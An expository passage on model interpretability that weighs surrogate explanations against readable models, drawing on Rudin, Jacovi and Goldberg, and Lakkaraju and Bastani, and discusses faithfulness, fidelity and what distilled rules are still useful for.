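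An investigator who can query the model can answer this question much more easily, by changing a defendant's race, leaving everything else alone, and seeing whether the score changes. Setting *x*₁ to 1 and *x*₂ to −1 likewise distinguishes the two models in Lakkaraju and Bastani's proof. Someone who has only a file of past scores can't run such tests. Even with access, changing one feature alone can produce a combination of features unlike any in the training data, and a model may also depend on race indirectly through a postcode.

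Rudin argues more broadly that people should use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones. If an explanation were completely faithful, she argues, it would equal the original model, and nobody would need the original. If it is right only 90% of the time, a user can't tell which tenth is wrong and so can't trust the explanation or the original model. She also argues that readable models aren't usually less accurate. In data from Broward County, Florida, a list of three rules based on age, sex and number of past offenses predicted new arrests as accurately as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors.

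An exact copy of a model doesn't always explain the model or make it unnecessary. A born-again tree gives exactly the same answers as the forest it copies, but it can be too large to read, and then it does neither. A rule that matches the model 90% of the time is hard to trust when the errors could be anywhere. This objection is weaker when the investigator knows that the rule holds for one group of accounts and fails for another.

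Rudin's claim about accuracy mainly concerns tables with meaningful columns, and the results for sequences are less encouraging. On the Rolling Mill data, the readable RULES network was less than half as accurate as a transformer, though on the Commits data the two were almost equal. Rudin has also proposed that organizations introducing an opaque model should have to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task. That seems reasonable for sequences too, since the only way to learn how much accuracy a readable model would lose is to try one.

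In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation *plausible* if it convinces people and *faithful* if it accurately represents how the model reached its prediction. They are wary even of readable models, and argue that calling a model "inherently interpretable" is a claim that needs testing. Their main example is attention, which researchers once treated as a built-in explanation until later work cast doubt on that. The warning has less force for a list of three rules, because the rules are the computation.

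They also identify the assumption that lets researchers treat fidelity as evidence about reasoning: two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. Models that reason identically do give identical answers, so a disagreement proves that the student's reasoning differs from the teacher's somewhere, and low fidelity can refute an explanation. But models can also give identical answers through different reasoning, as the two transformers that attend in opposite directions show, so high fidelity can't confirm an explanation.

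Asking people whether an explanation helps doesn't show whether it reflects the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn when to trust the model and do better at their task, although the highlights had nothing to do with the model's reasoning. J-Miner's text reader actually gave convincing reasons that the teacher didn't have. It came closer to the teacher's answers while getting more of the signals wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg also advise against judging faithfulness by the correct labels, because an explanation has to cover the model's mistakes too, and the fidelity-accuracy dilemma leads to the same advice.

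### What a surrogate is still good for

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that every explanation simplifies, so it must go wrong somewhere and critics can always find a counterexample. Rather than giving up on explanations, they suggest measuring *how* faithful each one is, separately for each task and each region of the inputs. Rudin also suggests a more accurate name for many so-called explanations, "summaries of predictions", which she says would mislead fewer people.

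In the counting rule example, the model flagged exactly those of last year's accounts that had both a password change and a gift-card purchase, but it does not flag accounts because they have both. A description of which accounts it flagged, including the range in which the rule holds, is all a manager needs to plan staffing for similar accounts.

A stated range can also show where a surrogate works well. Chlenski and colleagues used the open model Qwen 2.5-14B to predict which sentence of a passage mattered most to GPT-4o. In the third of cases where one sentence gave the strongest support for the answer, Qwen picked the right sentence 82% of the time, compared with 29% for chance and 63% for choosing the sentence with the most words in common. In the remaining cases, Qwen was right only 47% of the time. Reporting both figures, rather than a single average, helps users decide when to rely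 on Qwen.

A student can uncover a real error in the teacher even if it has the wrong mechanism. When the search for an automaton produced the string "25.net", running the email classifier on it proved that the classifier accepted an address without an @ sign. Students are useful here because they make definite predictions, and each disagreement reveals either a flaw in the student or something unexpected about the teacher.

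Distilled rules can also supply hypotheses for stronger tests. Biloš and colleagues value their rules as simple, falsifiable descriptions that indicate which layer to examine and which attacks to try, and they say the rules are not claims about internal computation. Rai and colleagues similarly sort examples by which connections seem to matter, and treat the resulting groups as guesses about separate mechanisms. A distilled rule such as "some g comes immediately after a p" could likewise give an investigator a reason to look for units that store information about the previous event.

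People were less easily misled about the bail model when they could ask questions. Lakkaraju and Bastani let six other law students explore the model with MUSE, which can show separate rules for each race or gender on request, and only one student trusted the model. The same kind of program had generated the misleading rules, but this time the users chose what to look at. Six people is a very small sample, and the method works only if users think to ask about the right features.
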